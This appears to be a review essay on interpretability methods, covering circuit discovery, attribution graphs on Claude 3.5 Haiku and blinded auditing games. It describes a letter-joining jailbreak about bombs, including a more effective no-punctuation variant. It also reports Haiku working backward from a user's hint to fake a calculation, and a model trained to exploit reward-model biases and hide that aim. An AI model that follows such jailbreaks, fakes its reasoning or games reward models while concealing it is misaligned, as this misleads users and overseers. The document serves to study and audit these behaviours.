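If averaging destroys the information, we can look at the scores before averaging them. In the example with X and Y, the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) are easy to tell apart.

Rai and colleagues do this by adding a step to the workflow. For each prompt, they record which connections account for 99% of the total score, then compress this very long record to 20 numbers. They use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the prompts into groups with similar records, without giving it the task or variant that each prompt came from. They then run ordinary circuit discovery on each group separately.

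In all three mixtures of different tasks, every group the method formed contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for sequence completion were highly faithful on sequence-completion prompts and scored close to zero on almost all indirect-object prompts, and the reverse held for the indirect-object circuits. When the researchers divided the prompts at random, every circuit was moderately faithful on prompts from both tasks.

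Results within a single task were weaker. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit had transferred, all of the indirect-object prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into a group made up mostly of their own variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. The resulting circuits clearly matched the two variants in four of the seven pairs and partly matched them in a fifth. A random division produced a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, grouping was not consistently better than a random division.

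The researchers also had to tell the algorithm how many groups to form within a task, because the usual rule for choosing the number produced too many. When they used that rule on the GPT-2 mixture, the algorithm formed seven groups from two tasks, and the differences between some of them were unclear. An auditor who did not know what to expect would have to work out which divisions reflect real differences in the mechanism, and what those differences are. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses.

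In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a circuit for a single prompt, without averaging or using a counterfactual. Their method identifies which earlier components caused each attention head to attend to a particular word. They applied it to many indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small and grouped the circuits by similarity. The circuits fell into two clear groups according to the order of the names.

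In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the recipient is the second of the two people. Several heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers' automatic labeling described as "second item in a parallel pair". This signal cannot identify the recipient in the Mary and John example, because Mary comes first. There the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The same head copies the name to the output in both cases, but it receives different information, which a circuit drawn as a list of heads would not show.

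This task-based study used ordinary prompts for the task and found an unexpected mechanism behind a behavior that researchers had studied closely since 2022. The evidence that the two mechanisms are separate is stronger than the evidence for what each one does. A language model wrote the labels, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had labels that reliably distinguished them from random text. The division also did not appear in another model, Pythia-160M, whose circuits varied more with the wording of the sentence than with the order of the names.

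### Surprises in the original study

In the original study, Wang and colleagues found more than the mechanism they had in mind, even without these later methods. They began with the three-step algorithm and found heads that carried out each step. Some heads detect a repeated name. Others use this information to turn attention away from that name, and a third set, the "name movers", copies the remaining name to the output. The researchers also found three things that the algorithm gave them no reason to expect.

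The backup heads, which take over the copying after a knockout, were the most surprising. To check that they had found every name mover, the researchers switched off all the ones they knew of, which should have made the model fail. The gap between the two names shrank by only 5%. They then traced the output again and selected the eight replacement heads with the strongest effect. Only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers before the intervention. One of the others seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so teaches it to work without them.

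They also found two heads that work against the correct answer. These "negative name movers" attend to a name and lower its score. They speculate that this makes the model less confident, which reduces the penalty when it is wrong.

The last surprise involved induction heads, which were already known to continue repeated patterns by helping the model predict "B" after "A" when the text has already contained "A B". In the indirect-object circuit, they instead helped indicate where the repeated name had first occurred. A researcher who assumed they were doing their usual job would have misunderstood the circuit.

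All three mechanisms were unexpected, but they help produce the behavior the researchers chose to study. Discovering them did not depend on a high faithfulness score. A simpler circuit without the backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's performance, while the complete circuit came within only 0.46. A team that wanted only a small, faithful circuit could have stopped at the simpler one. Wang and colleagues found more because they measured harmful effects as well as helpful ones and tested whether their account was complete.

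A further check suggested that the circuit was incomplete. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should affect them equally. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes, such as all the name movers. But when the researchers searched for sets that would break the match, they found some that left the circuit and the model 3.09 points apart, or 87% of the model's original gap. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so the test did not identify what the circuit was missing.

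### How much of a circuit belongs to the task

An unexpected component in a circuit may not be specific to the chosen task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined this by finding circuits for six tasks in five models, removing each circuit, and measuring how much the model's accuracy fell on that circuit's task and on the others.

When Li and Subramani removed circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, accuracy on a task fell almost as much from removing another task's circuit as from removing the task's own. With EAP-IG, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points. The circuits overlapped heavily because they used mostly the same MLP blocks. Among the components that all the tasks shared in one model, the few attention heads had general-purpose roles.

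Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task but varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in a single prompt's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of the prompts, compared with about 89% for heads and MLP blocks.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the failed transfers between addition and entity binding. Li and Subramani removed components and tested whether the model could still perform the task, while Rai and colleagues kept only certain connections and tested whether those were enough. Two tasks can depend on many of the same components but need different connections between them.

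The scoring method also affects which components a study finds. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with an alternative called relevance patching, measuring the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The evidence for a surprising component is therefore stronger when a second scoring method also finds it, or when a direct intervention confirms its role.

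### Old circuits on new prompts

A circuit can also lead researchers to inputs that were not in the dataset. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make mistakes when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the original prompt, so that each name appeared twice. The model scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

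Here a task-based study led to the discovery of a behavior on untried inputs. The broadest version of the argument from the dataset is therefore wrong, since researchers can reason from a mechanism to a prompt outside the dataset. The counterexample is modest, however, because the new prompts differ from the old ones by a single sentence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found them without knowing about the circuit. Nothing about the circuit would have led researchers to try a prompt on an unrelated subject.

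The result also raises a question that runs the other way. If the algorithm discards every repeated name, it has no basis for choosing when both names are repeated. Why did the model still usually get the answer right? Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the full model and the published circuit on prompts with one or two extra mentions of the correct name:

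| Prompt | Full model's gap between names | Circuit's gap between names | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Correct name twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Correct name three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model did worse on prompts with more mentions of the correct name, but the circuit did not. On the longest prompts, the circuit's preference for the correct name was more than twice as strong as the model's.

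The circuit and the full model behave differently because researchers ablate every path outside a circuit when they run it on its own. The published circuit had been found on sentences in which only "John" occurred twice, so it included a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but no path from a second "Mary". In the new test, those heads received information only about "John" and marked it as the repeated name, so the circuit predicted "Mary" with high confidence. In the full model, which keeps all its paths, one head divided its attention between the two repeated names, which made the prediction less certain.

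The high scores were therefore an artifact of the test and did not reveal a hidden ability in the circuit. However, the new prompts did show that the three-step algorithm is an incomplete description of the model, which chose correctly about 89% of the time in a situation where the algorithm gives no answer. This is evidence of an unexpected mechanism.

The heads generalized better than the algorithm. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the new prompts, they found all of the original heads again. The connections overlapped by 92% when the prompts had one extra mention of the correct name and by 85% when they had two, and the added connections came from the extra words. Researchers can therefore use a circuit to identify parts of the model that matter in a wider range of situations, even when their account of what those parts do is too simple.

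Even the original prompts can reveal unexpected behavior, because a circuit that matches the full model on average may differ from it on individual prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the prompts on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. They paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 altered ones, which supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, they compared the probabilities that the circuit and the model gave to every possible next token, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

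For the indirect-object circuit, the average divergence was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64. The worst cases often involved a romantic gift, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that components outside the circuit may be inactive in most sentences but active in romantic ones. If so, the model contains an unexpected mechanism that operates on some of the original task's prompts, and earlier studies missed it because romantic prompts made up a small part of the average.

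They did not trace the suspected components, so this remains a hypothesis. Their test was also stricter than the one used to find the circuit. It covered every possible next token instead of two names, so a large divergence does not necessarily mean that the circuit predicted the wrong name. The altered prompts could also mention a different place and object, whereas the original pairs differed only in the names.

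One of the three circuits had no such weakness. It describes how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year. Even in the circuit's ten worst cases, its most likely answer always matched the model's. The researchers could also explain those cases in advance. The starting year was very late in the century, which left few correct answers, while the altered prompt allowed almost any year.

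Searching for the worst case gives an auditor more information than an average does, but it requires many more samples. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,300 random samples are enough to put a limit on the divergence in 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. Covering 99.9% of cases with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000. Both limits apply only to inputs like the ones sampled. The indirect-object dataset had eight possible gifts, and the researchers expect larger differences on inputs outside it. They ask what would happen if Mary were secretly planning to give someone an atomic bomb.

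*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) recommends testing any claim about a task's circuit on several templates. It also proposes redefining a task as the collection of inputs that engage the same circuit. Prompts that differ in the order of the names, or in whether they mention a drink or a necklace, would then belong to the same task only if they engage the same circuit. Researchers do not yet have a principled way to tell which templates do, so they still have to decide which inputs to try and which to group together.

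## What unsupervised decomposition can reveal

An attribution graph explains one output token on one prompt. Unlike a task-based circuit study, it does not require a dataset of similar prompts or matched counterfactuals. Researchers at Anthropic presented the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs, extending an approach from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

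### From a prompt to an attribution graph

One of the simpler prompts in the second paper is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The output would be the same whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or had memorized a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder reproduces the output of one MLP block. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed output of that layer's MLP block and every later one, which makes the resulting graphs much simpler. The cross-layer transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. The researchers then substitute these features for the model's MLP neurons to create a replacement model.

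The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models for an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The largest replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of these prompts.

The researchers therefore correct the copy for the prompt they are studying. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real block's output, they add an error node that supplies the difference. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values from the original run. With these changes, the copy's output matches the model's exactly. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the copy and the model reach the output in the same way.

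Freezing the attention patterns, along with the scaling factors that the model applies between layers, also makes the influence of one feature on another easy to calculate. It is the first feature's activity multiplied by a fixed weight:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Suppose a "Texas" feature receives input from a "Dallas" feature with activity 2 and weight 0.6, and from a "state" feature with activity 1 and weight 0.3. Multiplying activity by weight gives contributions of 1.2 and 0.3. If an error node adds 0.1, the total is 1.6, and three quarters of it comes from "Dallas". If the total exceeds the "Texas" feature's threshold, it becomes that feature's activity. The graph records each contribution as an edge. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers can see how much an error contributes but not what produced it.

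The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. It typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the share of the behavior that the graph explains by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers label the features and group those that seem to play the same role. The paper's diagrams show these groups.

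The graph for the Dallas prompt contained both possible mechanisms. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the real one. Lindsey and colleagues took "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland and substituted them for the "Texas" features, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although the researchers had to inject them more strongly. They fixed their labels and groups before seeing the results of such tests, so they could not adjust the diagram to fit the results.

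Some of the agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic. The researchers hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so any effect on features before that layer has to match the graph. They therefore give the most weight to changes in what the model writes.

### A rhyme prepared at the line break

The best-known graph is of Haiku completing a rhyming couplet after researchers supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

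A model could improvise the second line, writing most of it without regard to the rhyme and then choosing a last word that both makes sense and rhymes with "grab it". Or it could first choose a possible last word and then write a line that leads up to it. Improvisation seems the natural guess because language models learn to predict one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues guessed the same, and expected to find features for the rhyme and features for the meaning acting together at the end of the line.

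When they traced the graph back from "rabbit", they instead found an important group of features on the line-break token, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features had positive connections to features at the end of the second line that promote saying "rabbit".

These were ordinary word features, the kind that are also active when the model reads about rabbits. An auditor who went through a list of feature labels would have learned only that Haiku has features for rabbits and habits. The evidence for planning was where the features were active and what they were connected to, so the discovery needed the graph as well as the decomposition.

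The researchers then changed the features at the line break and had the model write the whole second line, 500 times for each change. To suppress a feature, they set it to negative ten times its normal value.

| Change at the line break | Most common last words |
|---|---|
| None | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | it 30%, several others at 1% |
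| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| Suppress the "it" sound and inject an "ee" sound | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3% |

The features clearly affect how the line ends, but they control it imprecisely. Injecting "green" produced lines that end in "green", even though it does not rhyme with "grab it". Suppressing "rabbit" nearly eliminated that ending without making "habit" more common, and the most frequent replacement was "it", as in "The rabbit knew he really craved it".

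Planning here means that earlier features influence both the last word and the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues traced a second graph from the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features after "His hunger was", the model dropped the comparison and finished with "a powerful habit". They also suppressed both candidates and injected "green" at one position at a time, and this had an effect only at the line break.

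All of this concerns one couplet, but the researchers also tested a random sample of 25 poems. When they injected "rabbit" or "green", the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. One example they print as a success ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some words or that the model may not always plan. The injection result shows that the model can use a planned word when someone supplies one, but gives little evidence of how often the model supplies its own. An auditor who sees no planning feature in a graph therefore can't tell whether the model didn't plan or the transcoder missed the plan.

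### The search for planning in other models

Haiku is a closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on it. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object to this and to the complexity of cross-layer transcoders. They used a much simpler tool to look for the same behavior in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Researchers sorted words into ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ing", and generated 105 first lines for each. For a pair of families, they used difference-in-means to find the direction from one rhyme to the other. They then added 1.5 times that direction at a single token near the end of a new first line. In one case, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

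Steering at the last word of the first line made almost every model produce the new rhyme about as often as it normally produced the right one. The exceptions were a few of the models that were worst at rhyming to begin with. On its own, this result is also compatible with improvisation. If the intervention changes the sound stored at the end of the first line, a model that retrieves that sound only when it reaches the last word of its own line will also follow the new rhyme.

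Maar and colleagues also tested whether models choose the earlier words of a line to reach a planned rhyme. They took a finished second line, removed its last word, and gave it back to the model without the first line. If the model had written "And stood for years, enduring every" in order to reach "trick", it should complete the line with an "-ick" word more often than chance, even with nothing left to rhyme with. All the models did so. When the researchers steered the models toward a new rhyme family, the resulting lines led to it about as well as unsteered lines led to the original one. The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal and is present from 1 billion parameters, though weaker in small models.

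They could not confirm that the line break has a special role. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, while steering at the last word worked in every model. They also traced part of the mechanism in Gemma2 9B, where two attention heads read from the end of the first line. In four examples, patching only these heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. The heads attended to the same place throughout the second line but usually affected the next word only toward the end of that line.

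In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) came to a more restrained conclusion about rhyme because they set a higher standard for planning. Under their standard, a model plans only if it represents a specific future word or concept, and that representation causes it both to produce the word or concept and to write a context that suits it. Predicting the future word from the model's activations is not enough, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable even though it plans nothing.

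One study used transcoders and attribution graphs to examine Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Its clearest case of planning spans only a few words. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the noun. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when "an" was right, and its graphs contained features for words like "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching these features off made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly favored "a", multiplying the features' activations by five made "an" much more likely. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had some of the same features but failed more often.

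To test whether the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" directly, as a learned association, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features while they changed the planning features. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence ran through intermediate features that promote the article.

The results for couplets were different. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed correctly for more than half of 985 first lines, and models often identified a rhyme before reaching it. But even the large models seldom planned far ahead, and the researchers did not find the "rabbit" pattern, in which a word chosen at the start shapes the whole line.

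The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues steered the model toward a family of rhymes and found that its wording shifted to fit, but that shift could be limited to the last few words of a line. Hanna and Ameisen looked for a particular word influencing the line from early on, and a model could show the first effect without this one.

In one test, the third follow-up, *Where's the Plan?* (2026), looked for information about the coming rhyme by training probes at different positions, using 1,000 synthetic couplets for training and 200 for validation. If a model forms a plan at the line break, a probe there should be more accurate than one at the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3, this accuracy gap grew steadily with model size, from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, only the largest model in each family had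 a clear gap. This fits the finding that Gemma-3 27B can be steered at the line break, but by Hanna and Ameisen's standard, a probe cannot show that a model uses the information the probe detects.

So the discovery in Haiku holds up as an example of what a language model can do. Weaker forms of it are common, but its details do not carry over to all models. The follow-ups are not wholly independent of the original work, since Emmanuel Ameisen co-wrote one and Callum McDougall, an author of both Anthropic papers, co-wrote another. Anthropic has made the method easier to check by releasing a library for building attribution graphs on open models. Researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring features.

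### From a feature to an input nobody had chosen

Rhyming was a known behavior, so only the mechanism was surprising. In two other cases, a mechanism led Lindsey and colleagues to inputs they had not planned to study.

In the first example, Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel processes. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, while the other used something like a memorized table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. An auditor who relied on this explanation would have got the mechanism wrong.

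The researchers then looked at other texts from a large, varied collection that activated the "6 plus 9" feature. Many contained no visible sum. One was a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes. The last one had started at 6 minutes past the hour, so the model had to predict an end at minute 45. Another was a list of scientific references that cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing the feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998, confirming that the model used the same feature to work out the year.

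Here, a feature found on one prompt led researchers to inputs on unrelated subjects, because they had recorded its activity on text unrelated to the original question. One of those inputs was a list of references, which a study of addition built from templates would not have included. The circuit for indirect objects also led Wang and colleagues to new prompts, but those differed from the old ones by a single sentence. Recording a feature's activity on varied text therefore helps an auditor worried about behavior on untried inputs, though how much it reveals still depends on which texts the collection contains.

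The second case is closer to a safety problem. The researchers gave Haiku a jailbreak that asked it to join the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make the result. Haiku wrote the word, began to give instructions, and refused only in its second sentence. The graph suggested that Haiku had started to answer before it recognized the word, rather than recognizing it and deciding to comply. Separate features had each promoted one part of the answer, and nothing in the model had combined them into a representation of a bomb until Haiku had written the word.

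The graph also showed that features for the start of a new sentence contributed to the eventual refusal. This suggested that the model might take longer to refuse if it wrote without sentence breaks. Studying the mechanism led the researchers to a new harmful input, a version of the jailbreak that also asked for no punctuation and was somewhat more effective.

The prediction succeeded even though the graph left out much of the explanation. When the researchers switched off the "new sentence" features and kept the attention patterns frozen, Haiku refused directly. When they let the attention patterns change, it kept complying. The important part of the mechanism therefore seemed to run through attention, which the graph treats as fixed. The graph also could not explain why Haiku did not refuse as soon as it had written the word. Explaining that required knowing why certain features had stayed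 mostly inactive, but a graph contains only active features, so the researchers had to search for the others separately.

### When the researchers had a clear guess

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written steps do not always match the computation behind the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two in three examples. In one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as its written steps described. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23423, which it cannot calculate directly. Its written steps described using a calculator, but it did not have one, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation. The researchers conclude that it was probably guessing, though they cannot rule out a computation that the graph missed.

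In the third example, the user asked for the same cosine as one step in a longer problem, with the next step being to multiply it by 5. The user also said they had worked out a final answer of 4 by hand. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and for the multiplication by 5 led to 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. The model had worked backward from the user's answer and presented 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine.

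The interventions supported this account. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. The researchers also varied the user's suggested answer, which required no access to the model's internals. Haiku's reasoning about the cosine consistently reached whatever answer the user suggested, while its answer for the square root stayed correct.

Lindsey and colleagues offer this as a proof of concept for auditing hidden reasoning, since it exposed a failing that the reply alone did not show. But they acknowledge that the example is somewhat artificial and that they analyzed these prompts with "a clear guess" about what they would find. Other researchers had already shown that hints can bias a model's written reasoning. The graph gave a detailed account of a failure that the team suspected, on a prompt chosen to provoke it.

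In the rhyming example, by contrast, the team expected improvisation and changed its mind after seeing the graph. This affects how far to trust the labels, because people decide what each feature represents and which features belong together, and they are more likely to see the pattern they expect. Any such bias would have worked against the rhyming result but in favor of the cosine result, so the cosine result depends more on the interventions and on the test with different hints.

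Both cases also show the model working backward from a goal to the steps that lead to it. A commenter on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about the two papers, suggested that faked reasoning may be a special case of planning ahead. If so, the couplet example would be somewhat relevant to deception, even though writing a rhyme isn't deceptive.

### The argument for beginning with few assumptions

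Generalizing from their cases, Lindsey and colleagues argue that training gives a network little guidance about how to perform a task, so the network may develop mechanisms that nobody anticipates. Once researchers have a hypothesis about a mechanism, they can often test it with simpler tools, such as linear probes. Forming the hypothesis will often be the hardest step, especially as models become more capable. Lindsey and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers begin by examining the network with as few assumptions as possible.

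The first premise is plausible, but the support for it is mostly the researchers' own sense of surprise, as they acknowledge. They did not preregister their guesses by writing them down before they looked, and they did not compare their method with another under blinded conditions. They write that their "subjective answer is yes" to whether they found mechanisms they could not have guessed, but people are poor judges of what they would have guessed once they know the answer. The researchers do state what they had expected in the case of the couplet. *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, Perrigo's article in TIME magazine, also reports that expectation, but both accounts date from after the discovery.

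It is also unclear how hard the answer was to guess. Before 2025, researchers had found that a chess-playing network represented future moves, and that they could sometimes read a language model's later words from its earlier activations. The paper describes only two ways to write a couplet, improvisation and planning, so anyone who listed both would have had the right hypothesis. The mechanism for addition seems harder to guess in full, because it combines an approximate sum with a table of final digits, but other researchers had already proposed that language models do arithmetic with a collection of separate rules of thumb.

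Chosen-task studies can also find surprising mechanisms. Wang and colleagues began with a chosen task and an expected algorithm, and were surprised to find backup heads and heads that work against the right answer. The first premise therefore supports looking carefully inside the model by either method, not decomposition alone. The researchers behind the decomposition paper also chose examples in which they had learned something, and their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

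The second premise has better support, much of which came later. Once the Haiku study had suggested that models plan rhymes, Maar and colleagues could look for planning in 23 models using only average activations, without training a transcoder for any of them. The test was simple to run, but its results are harder to interpret because there is disagreement over what counts as planning.

The same evidence can also be used to argue against the method. If planning was one of two obvious possibilities and was simple to test for, someone could have tested for it without building a graph. Lindsey and colleagues reply that the difficulty of guessing and the difficulty of testing multiply. If each test takes a week, a project that needs two guesses takes two weeks at most, while one that needs fifty takes about a year. Decomposition takes a lot of work at the start but makes each later question quicker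 to explore. By this reasoning, it has little value for a question like "does the model improvise or plan?" and much more when nobody can write a short list of plausible mechanisms.

A correct general idea of a mechanism may also not be enough to find its details. A researcher who suspected planning would still have to identify which candidate words the model represented and how they affected the rest of the line. The paper acknowledges that a computer can search some details exhaustively, such as the layer or token at which a computation happens. The line break is one such detail, so it is weaker evidence for the method than its prominence in the story suggests.

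The year before, Vilas and colleagues objected to calls for studying networks without prior theories, and their objection also applies to the conclusion that research should begin with few assumptions. They point out that a bottom-up researcher has already chosen which components to analyze, at what level of detail, under what conditions, and which behaviors to measure as the response, and then relies on a person to interpret the results. These choices are unavoidable because nobody can search every possibility.

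The attribution graph work involved each of these choices. The researchers picked the prompts, and a couplet was a good place to look for planning. They also labeled the features and decided which ones to group. One feature in the "Texas" group was specifically about Texas law and government, a detail they judged irrelevant to a question about state capitals. Fixing the labels before the interventions prevents one kind of error, but labeling and grouping still depend on the researchers' judgment.

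The method also assumes that an explanation will consist of sparse features in the MLP blocks, each standing for a separate concept, with attention held constant. Mechanisms that do not fit this form may be missing from the graph. This happened with the refusal after a new sentence and in the cosine example, where the graph could not show why the model attended to the user's hint. When Haiku had to name the opposite of "small", the graph also omitted an important interaction between the antonym and large-size features, because it ran through attention.

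Decomposition therefore makes fewer assumptions about which mechanism a model uses, which allowed the team to find the "rabbit" features that contradicted its expectation. But it makes strong assumptions about what kinds of mechanism exist, and these cause omissions that someone reading a finished graph will not always notice.

Lindsey and colleagues call simpler top-down methods complementary to their own and expect them to keep making substantial contributions, especially if AI systems help to propose hypotheses and test them automatically. Research on rhyming has already combined both approaches. A decomposition suggested the mechanism, a study of a chosen task measured how common it was, and Hanna and Ameisen used further graphs to show that Qwen-3 models seldom plan so far ahead.

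We lack a direct comparison in which one team uses decomposition, another does not, and neither knows what there is to find. Lindsey and colleagues traced the features behind a hidden objective that other researchers had planted in a model, but they knew what the objective was. Another commenter on Anthropic's post hoped to see circuit tracing tried in settings with more outside checks on the answer, such as hard auditing games, in which investigators search for a behavior that someone else has planted.

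## Blinded audits of models with hidden objectives

Auditing games provide the outside check that the attribution-graph work lacked. Researchers have run them with teams of people and with AI agents.

### A model that learned to please its graders

The best-known auditing game used a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models. A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people will rate a reply, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. Its predictions have systematic errors, or biases, so a chatbot can score well by exploiting these biases instead of helping the user.

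Marks and his collaborators built the model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later made a second version from an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Both versions went through three stages of training:

1. The model learned about the biases from synthetic documents. These described 52 biases and attributed them to an Oxford study that never took place. According to the documents, for example, reward models favor recipes that contain chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.
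2. The model learned to act on nearly all of the biases, but the researchers held 5 back.
3. The model learned to conceal what it was doing.

The model also exploited the biases the researchers had held back. This suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a set of separate habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. So people can discover a hidden objective they did not plant, at least in this model. But this result alone does not show how much decomposition contributed, and the model had other weaknesses.

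One weakness was that the model leaked information when it was not speaking as the assistant. When Marks and his collaborators had it write the user's next message, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it continue a third-person description of an assistant behaving strangely, 11.4% did, so someone without access to the model's internals could expect five or six leaks in 50 samples. Neither technique worked on the replica.

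The SAE in the original audit also had an unusual advantage. Its training data included the synthetic documents, so it could learn features for the biases that the model was exploiting. For the replica, Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard SAE that had not been trained on those documents. They added up each feature's activity on the token that marks the assistant's turn and examined the 20 most active features. One of them was active where the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a movie, urging the user to vote or adding needless decimal places.

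In the unaltered Llama model, this feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects. An auditor would have learned nothing about reward models from a label based on that text. The auditor would have had to look at where the feature was active in the replica's replies and notice what those places had in common. The researchers already knew the pattern and did not run a game with the replica, so they were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not know the pattern.

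Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, gave the original auditing game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyze data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

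### Tracing the objective with the answer in hand

In their unblinded study of the original model, Lindsey and colleagues trained a 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder on pretraining text and the synthetic documents, but no dialogs. One of its features represented the biases as the invented study described them. In pretraining text, this feature was active almost only in passages about the invented study or its biases.

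The researchers then wrote 100 short questions and statements and formatted each one as a dialog between "Human" and "Assistant". The feature was active in all 100. Without the dialog format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. One of the biases concerns poems. The researchers concluded that the biases had become part of the assistant character that the model plays, so the model represents them in every conversation.

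Attribution graphs linked this feature and several others related to the biases to the model's output. After a one-line poem, for example, the bias features and the poetry features together activated features for adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of an extra verse about the poem from about 48% to about 12%.

In another example, the user asked for a list of top law schools. After listing them, the model urged the user in 42% of samples to call 9-1-1 about any crime, and in 56% to vote. Suppressing the bias features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

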